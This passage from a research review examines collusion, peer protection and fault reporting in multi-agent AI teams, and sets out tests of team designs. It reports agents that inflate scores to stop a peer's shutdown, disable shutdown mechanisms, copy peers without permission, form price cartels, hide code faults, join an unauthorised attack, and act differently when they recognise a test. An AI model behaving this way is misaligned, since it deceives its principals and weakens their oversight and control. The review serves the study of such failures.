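The reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 models. Victims on the stronger models still gave the two offenders almost nothing, so it didn't lead to forgiveness. This fits Chen's view that agents follow what the group visibly approves of. It also means a team can recover its cohesion after exposing a member's misconduct, so developers don't have to choose between an honest team and a cohesive one.

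### Protecting AI peers and human colleagues

Potter and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models sometimes resist the shutdown of another agent. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* describes a replication on five models. In one task, models had information that a low score would get a peer shut down, and some inflated the score for the peer's poor work. In other tasks, models disabled the shutdown mechanism or saved a copy of the peer without permission. They protected peers with a good record of cooperation more often than peers with a bad one. The replication found the same trend in most scenarios, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points.

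To test whether this reflects loyalty among AI systems, the replication replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models tested showed no significant difference in how often they protected the human and the AI. With about 50 runs in each condition, the test could have missed a moderate difference, but it is still evidence against the idea that models protect peers because they are fellow AIs. A general reluctance to harm a colleague would explain both results. In the reporting model, shutdown or dismissal makes *L* so large that even a small *a* can keep a reviewer silent.

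The models often knew they were disobeying their instructions. An AI classifier found that in 99% of the transcripts where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, the model had noticed the conflict and given a reason for going ahead. Repeating the instruction more clearly may therefore not help much. Some models, especially Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, openly refused the task instead. Open refusal also protects the peer, but the principal knows about it and can give the job to someone else.

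### Humans as the other group

An agent team's principal is usually a person or a company run by people, so it matters whether agents treat humans as an out-group. Wang and colleagues gave 64 agents payment tables like Tajfel's, with thirteen columns. Column 7 was roughly neutral, and lower numbers favoured the agent's own group. In one kind of table, the agents' average choice was 2.84 when the other group was also made up of AI agents, which is strong favouritism. When they learned that the other group consisted of humans, the average was 6.95. The favouritism also disappeared in the other two kinds of table.

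The bias returned when the researchers undermined the agents' belief that the other group was human, and the average fell as low as 2.22. A safeguard that stopped unverified claims about identity from changing this belief brought the average back to 6.70. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly, but apply it only when they believe they are dealing with humans.

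The result is partly reassuring. When the agents believed what they were told, they saw one group as AI and the other as human, but they still did not favour their own. A boundary that excludes humans is therefore not enough to turn agents against them. However, the norm depends on that belief, and an agent in a long task may read hundreds of messages from its peers and very few from its principal. The experiment was also an easy test of fairness, because the agents gave up nothing by being fair. They never had to choose between protecting a peer and telling a principal the truth.

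### Is shared identity the cause?

These experiments show that agents can collude, but not that a shared identity makes them collude more. None of them compared how often agents reported one another in teams with a common name and in teams without one. Several other explanations fit the evidence at least as well as a shared identity does.

**Shared incentives** explain most of what the sellers did, and the alliance in the processor queue. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that should have been working separately made contact with one another and took part in an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that an AI classifier tagged 97 of a sample of 100 agents that joined as seeking information about their scoring, and 21 as helping peers. The tags could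 overlap, and the investigators did not check them in detail.

The prices may match because the sellers reason identically. Anthropic discusses the pricing games among failures that arise because agents running the same model in the same situation tend to act alike. Sellers that reason alike could reach the same high price without agreeing on it, much as agents in a similarity equilibrium expect their choices to match. Replacing some sellers with models from another family would help separate this explanation from one based on incentives. If the price stayed high in the mixed market, incentives would be the more likely cause.

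Training can also make agents cooperate with one another too readily. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Anderson discusses subagent training, in which developers train agents to work under a coordinating agent. OpenAI believes this training played an important role in making its agents defer to others. An agent that has learned to accept other agents' requests might help another agent hide a fault for the same reason it would help fix one.

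Training can produce cartels. In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which models run competing businesses, Claude formed illegal cartels after Anthropic had trained it to resist exploitation by other agents. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training and to training aimed at business tasks, and it disappeared when Anthropic removed both from the training of Opus 4.8. None of the experiments provides evidence this strong that a shared identity causes collusion.

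A shared identity probably adds little when collusion is already profitable, as it was for the sellers. It could matter more in code review, where an agent often gives up nothing by doing a favour. Bare labels influenced Chen's agents most under that same condition. A shared name could plausibly lead reviewers to stay silent about problems, though nobody has yet demonstrated this.

### Bringing the principal into the group

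A developer could define Team Orion to include the people the agents work for. In the reporting model, this restores reporting if it raises *h* enough. Including them in name alone may not do that, just as belonging to one army did not stop Swiss soldiers from favouring their own platoons. The principal probably has to take part regularly in the team's work, for example by answering questions and responding to reports.

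The agents also need reliable information about who the principal is. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping this information in protected fields that the system checks at the start of each task, and screening new claims about identity before an agent stores them in memory. These measures would help against a peer that falsely claims to speak for the principal.

Even a real bond with the principal would not have protected the customers in the pricing games. Suppose reporting a price agreement would cost the seller's own principal 10, so that *B* = −10. With *r* = 1, the left side of the condition falls from −2 when *h* is 0.3 to −5 when *h* is 0.6, so an agent that cares more about its principal is less likely to report. This is the agent version of unethical pro-organizational behaviour. Including the principal in the shared identity is therefore a remedy for collusion against the principal,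 but it can make collusion against outsiders worse.

### Loyalty to a purpose

Developers could instead ask agents to be loyal to a purpose, such as delivering correct code and disclosing known faults. Some evidence from humans supports this. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (2023) found that people were less dishonest after committing to an honesty oath, but committing to another person had no effect. Similarly, the remedy that worked best for Lei and colleagues' biased agents was instructing them to judge answers by their factual correctness.

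A purpose of this kind adds to *r*. With the identity that covered only the agents, *r* would have to rise from 1 to more than 3 before the reviewer reported. An instruction may not be enough, since Huang and colleagues found that warnings against collusion often failed when agents still gained from colluding and nothing in the environment enforced the rule. The purpose also has to include the duty to consult or inform the principal, because Anthropic's agents with conflicting tasks had clear purposes, but some still agreed to truces that abandoned their users' instructions.

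Agents tend to copy their group, so a log in which the team thanks a reviewer for reporting a fault may encourage reporting more than a statement of purpose would.

Rewarding reports is riskier. Suppose the code is sound and the principal would lose 5 from a false report. A reviewer with *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2 compares −0.5 with 2 and doesn't report a fault. If the developer raises *r* to 4 by rewarding every report, the reviewer compares 2.5 with 2 and reports a fault that doesn't exist. Rewards should therefore depend on confirmation of the fault, for example by a test that the code fails.

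### Reviewers from other groups

A reviewer from outside the team should have a low *a*. Anderson recommends running monitoring systems on different models from the agents they watch, ideally models from different families, because copies of one model may start misbehaving together in the same situation. This advice conflicts with crossing roles, which brings reviewers and writers closer together. One compromise is to keep crossed roles for everyday reviews and send a random sample of changes to an outside reviewer.

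A reviewer that runs on a different model can still lack independence in other ways. If its own score depends on the team finishing quickly, it has the same reason as the rest of the team to let faults pass. If it has a private channel to the writers, they can agree on what to report. And if it has read that a writer cooperated very well in the past, it may protect that writer, as the models in the peer-shutdown experiments did. A better arrangement gives the reviewer the code, the requirements and the test results, but not the team's conversations. Changing reviewers often would also make it harder for them to trade favours with writers.

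An outsider can be too harsh, though. A reviewer hostile to the writer's family might have an *a* of −0.2. With *r* back at 1, it would make the same false report, because −0.5 is greater than −2. A developer who checks only the code the outsider approved will never discover this, so the checks should also include code it rejected.

AI reviewers can catch collusion, but adding more of them has limits too. Anderson warns that using another model as a grader will not solve the problem if training still rewards the bad behaviour, because the agents are then under pressure to hide it better or to collude with the grader.

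Changing the stakes can remove some of those reasons. In the processor queue, a fee for favours weakened an alliance. In code review, a developer could respond to a report with a correction instead of a penalty for the writer. If this lowers *L* from 10 to 5, a reviewer with *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.6 compares 4 with 3 and reports the fault, even though it cares about its peer as much as before.

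## Testing a team design before relying on it

Nobody appears to have shown that a shared name or cross-cutting roles make a mixed team of AI agents fairer, or that a shared name leads reviewers to hide faults. A developer can test for both the benefit and the harm in the same experiment.

### The design

For example, a test could use a team of eight agents, four from family A and four from family B, in which four agents write code and four review it. Each agent has a fixed name, such as agent_3, and every message header shows the sender's name and role. Depending on the version of the team, the header adds the sender's family, the common name "Team Orion", or nothing. The roles either match the families or cut across them. The three headers and two role arrangements give six versions, which experimenters call arms.

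| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Team name against family labels | The combined effect of removing the labels and adding the name |
| Team name against no group label | The effect of the name alone |
| Crossed against aligned roles, with family labels | The effect of crossing, plus the effect of giving models different jobs |
| Crossed against aligned roles, with no group label | Mainly the effect of giving models different jobs |

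The last comparison is needed because crossing roles gives some models jobs they do less well. Suppose crossing lowers the success rate from 80% to 76% without labels, but raises it from 70% to 74% with family labels. If the change of jobs alone lowers the success rate by four points in both cases, crossing has reduced the harm done by the labels by eight points. A developer who looked only at the labelled teams would see a gain of just four points.

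### What to measure

A test of favouritism should require agents to give something up, since favours that take nothing from the giver exaggerate the effect of a label. At the end of the project, each agent could receive ten units of computing time to keep for its own work or share among a teammate from each family and a stranger from another team. The stranger is needed because agents that can't see family labels can hardly favour their own family, whatever effect the team name has. If agents on a team named Orion give strangers a smaller share than unlabelled agents do, the name has created a new in-group.

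Success should mean passing tests that the agents never see, because reviewers who protect one another will approve bad code. The number of tokens per successful run is a good measure of compute use. In Del Giudice and colleagues' two games, family labels multiplied this number by 1.5 to 2.2.

Testing whether agents report faults requires planting some. The experimenter could give every agent, including the writers, a change that carries a teammate's name and contains one fault, then ask the agent to report on it privately to the principal. Each agent should also receive a change with no faults, so that an agent that complains about everything doesn't look honest.

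An agent that stays silent about a fault may have missed it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a benchmark of 240 teamwork tasks. In some tasks, a scripted teammate falsifies or hides a result and asks the agent to go along. Each model first tries every task alone with all the facts, and only the tasks it solves count towards its score. A developer could likewise give the work containing each planted fault to a fresh copy of the model outside any team, then test the team using only the faults that copy finds.

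A test can also have a teammate admit its misconduct. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave teams of three agents coding tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions. In some teams, a scripted fourth agent announced in the chat that it had cheated to pass its own faulty test. About 30% of the agents in those teams mentioned this in their final reports, but that average doesn't describe any of the models, because the rate was 87% to 97% for the Claude models and at most 20% for the others. A model that almost never reports a teammate also can't be used to test whether a team name reduces reporting, because its rate can hardly fall any further.

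Automatic scoring can also go wrong. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scores an experiment on three travel-planning agents with planted errors, such as weather for the wrong month. The original scoring penalised agents for repeating an error in order to report it. The supposedly clean version also named the wrong airport in the booking agent's background. Agents could instead report faults on a form that gives the file and line, so that a program can check them.

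### Why cooperation and reporting belong together

When reviewers stay silent about faults, a team can look better on other measures because reviews finish sooner, the agents argue less and the developer receives fewer complaints. Suppose 200 of a team's changes are faulty. If reviewers report 80% of them, 40 get through. If they report only 65%, 70 get through, but the team may finish earlier and use fewer tokens.

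Measuring only fault reporting would be just as misleading, since a team of hostile reviewers might report every real fault, invent others and never finish the program. A developer also cannot infer one kind of behaviour from the other. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 100% of the tests of reporting misconduct but only 54% of those requiring initiative, such as helping a struggling colleague.

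The developer should decide before the experiment how large a drop in fault reporting would rule out a design. Otherwise, a developer who sees a team finish in half the time may be tempted to accept a few more hidden faults.

### Controls

Extra experimental arms can test other explanations for a result. One arm can shuffle the labels, giving agents false model families, to show whether a split follows the labels or the models themselves. If reviewers keep rejecting code from family B's models however it is labeled, the likely cause is the code's quality or style, and a team name probably won't help.

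Designers can repeat Chen's test of whether agents recognise one another from the log by renaming teammates just before the agents share out their computing time. If favouritism disappears only when the names change, hiding the family labels in an established team will do little to reduce it.

**Scripted histories** separate the effect of a team name from the effect of copying. A name might make the first few reviews kinder, and agents might then copy those reviews, so that the name itself no longer matters. Giving every arm the same log rules this out. A harder test uses a log in which Orion agents treat one another unfairly. If labelled agents who read this log are still fairer to teammates than unlabelled agents who read it, copying can't be the whole explanation.

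The scripts' content about honesty also has to match, because even one message can change how many agents cheat. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, 62.9% of agents cheated when the scripted teammate was silent, 66.2% when it said it had cheated, and 55.7% when it said it had reported the problem.

**Reworded prompts** help show whether a result depends on a particular phrase. Chen's history effect disappeared on gpt-4.1-mini under one of four wordings, so each arm should use several wordings equally often. No wording should tell Orion agents to support one another, because the experiment would then measure whether they follow that instruction.

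The developer should test the design with several model families because a result may hold for only one pair. Ozer and colleagues found differences in reporting rates between models that were far larger than most effects a team name is likely to have. The developer should therefore report results for each combination of models separately before averaging them.

A **stated shared incentive** tests whether the team name works only by suggesting that the agents will succeed or fail together. One arm can tell the agents this directly, for example by saying that a single set of tests decides everyone's score, without naming the group or calling it a team. If this works as well as "Team Orion", the agents may be responding to what they expect to gain, and a developer can state the incentive and avoid the group loyalty that a name might create. The actual scoring rule must be the same in every arm.

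### How many teams

Suppose the developer wants to detect a fall in fault reporting from 80% to 65%. The usual formula for the number of independent observations in each arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two reporting rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With rates of 0.80 and 0.65, *n* is about 136.

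That does not mean 136 agents, or 17 teams of eight. Agents in a team read the same messages and copy one another, so eight reports from one team contain less information than eight reports from separate teams. If *m* is the number of agents per team and *ρ* is the correlation between teammates' reports, the required number of observations grows by the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With eight agents per team and a correlation of 0.3, the sample size must be multiplied by 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1. Each arm then needs 136 × 3.1, or about 422 agents, which is 53 teams, so all six arms need 318 teams. If each team used as many tokens as Del Giudice and colleagues' nine-agent teams did on science questions, the total would be about 100 to 110 million tokens, though real software projects would probably use more.

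The correlation of 0.3 is a guess, and a small pilot should replace it with an estimate. The number of teams per arm depends heavily on it, and even more on the size of the fall:

| Fall in reporting | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 65% | 29 | 53 | 77 |
| 80% to 70% | 62 | 113 | 164 |
| 80% to 75% | 232 | 423 | 614 |

With ten teams per arm and a correlation of 0.3, the experiment would detect the 15-point fall only about 23% of the time. Running more teams would help more than adding agents to each, because a team of eight is worth about 2.6 independent observations and a team of sixteen only about 2.9.

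Even a test with 53 teams per arm would detect a fall of five points only about 17% of the time. A result that isn't statistically significant would therefore be poor evidence that a team name is safe. The developer should look at the largest fall consistent with the data, and reject the design if that fall would be unacceptable. Estimating the benefit of crossed roles takes about twice as many teams per arm for an effect of the same size, because the estimate combines the random error of four arms instead of two.

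### Can simulated teams be trusted?

Critics of research on simulated agent societies argue that many experiments build their results into the instructions. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked 576 studies from 350 papers against six principles, such as giving agents a memory and not steering them towards the expected result. They found that 91.1% broke at least one.

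They also repeated five experiments with changes. In one, the original instructions told agents to show confirmation bias, and an average of 56% of them came to believe a piece of fake news. Without that instruction, the average fell to 33%. A simulation of growing friendship networks was less fragile and produced a similar pattern after it was redesigned.

Zhou and colleagues are also concerned that models recognise the experiment. When they showed six recent models the instructions from these studies, the models correctly identified the aim in 65.2% of cases. The rate was about 84% for strategic games and 47% for studies of collaboration and division of labour. This is a good reason to test agents on ordinary programming work where possible, instead of on payment tables that resemble Tajfel's.

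Zhou and colleagues criticise claims about human society, and say their principles don't apply to studies of how a group of machines behaves. A developer's test of coding agents is such a study. It still matters whether the agents know they are being tested, because agents that recognise a test of honesty may report faults during the test and stay silent about them in real work.

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raises a related objection to an experiment in which agents repeatedly met in pairs and earned points for choosing the same word. Whole populations came to share a word, which the experimenters interpreted as a convention emerging spontaneously. Barrie and Törnberg described the rules to 14 models, and most identified the coordination game and the strategy of repeating a successful choice. The agents might therefore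 have been reproducing published research from their training data.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the experimenters, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, argue that knowing the game doesn't tell an agent which of two equivalent words will win. They also point out that small groups of agents that always used another word could overturn an established convention, although the textbook advice is to keep using the word that works. These are good arguments that the agents responded to one another, but weaker arguments that their agreement was surprising. The experimenters accept that prior knowledge can spoil other experiments. When they asked models about the ultimatum game, a well-known bargaining experiment, most said they had based their choices on existing research.

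A model may also show less bias when it sees "Team Orion" because it has read that a common identity reduces bias. The log of unfair Orion agents would test this, as Chen's scripted logs did for favouritism. A model that is just following what it read should treat its teammates well whatever the log contains.

Even when the behaviour is real, its cause may be unclear. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, point out that agents may cooperate because they share expectations, imitate one another or hope for better treatment. They had twelve agents play a public goods game and, after every round, asked each agent what others typically gave and what people ought to give. Asking these questions and showing agents their earlier answers raised contributions by 0.58 to 1.39 points out of ten on the four models tested. A questionnaire about belonging to Team Orion could change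 behaviour in the same way. The experimenter can avoid this by copying an agent's context, questioning the copy and letting the original continue without the questions.

### From small teams to large ones

The researchers who studied shared words later tested whether the number of agents matters. In Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, agents again met in random pairs and chose between two words, remembering only their last five meetings. For one pair of words, GPT-4o had no initial preference, but its populations increasingly settled on the same one:

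| Agents | Share of agreements on the favoured word |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A test with only three agents would have shown a modest bias, but not that the bias would decide the outcome in a large population. In another case, individual Llama agents preferred one word, but populations of six or more tended to settle on the other. The population size at which the outcome became fully predictable ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

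These populations had no rival groups, roles or faults to report, and every agent in a population ran on the same model, so we can't use the experiment to predict whether a team name would help more or less in a larger team. Other evidence on team size is mixed. In Del Giudice and colleagues' games, family labels did more harm in larger teams, but Chen's history effect weakened as teams grew. Wu and colleagues found that models that reliably report a single dishonest teammate can miss misconduct in larger teams because they don't inspect everything.

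Flint and colleagues could study thousands of agents with little computation because an agent that chooses between two words and remembers five meetings has only 1,365 possible memories. They recorded how likely the model was to choose each word given each memory, then simulated the populations from those probabilities. A coding agent's log has too many possible contents for this method, so a developer who plans to use 40 agents will have to run at least some of the arms with 40.
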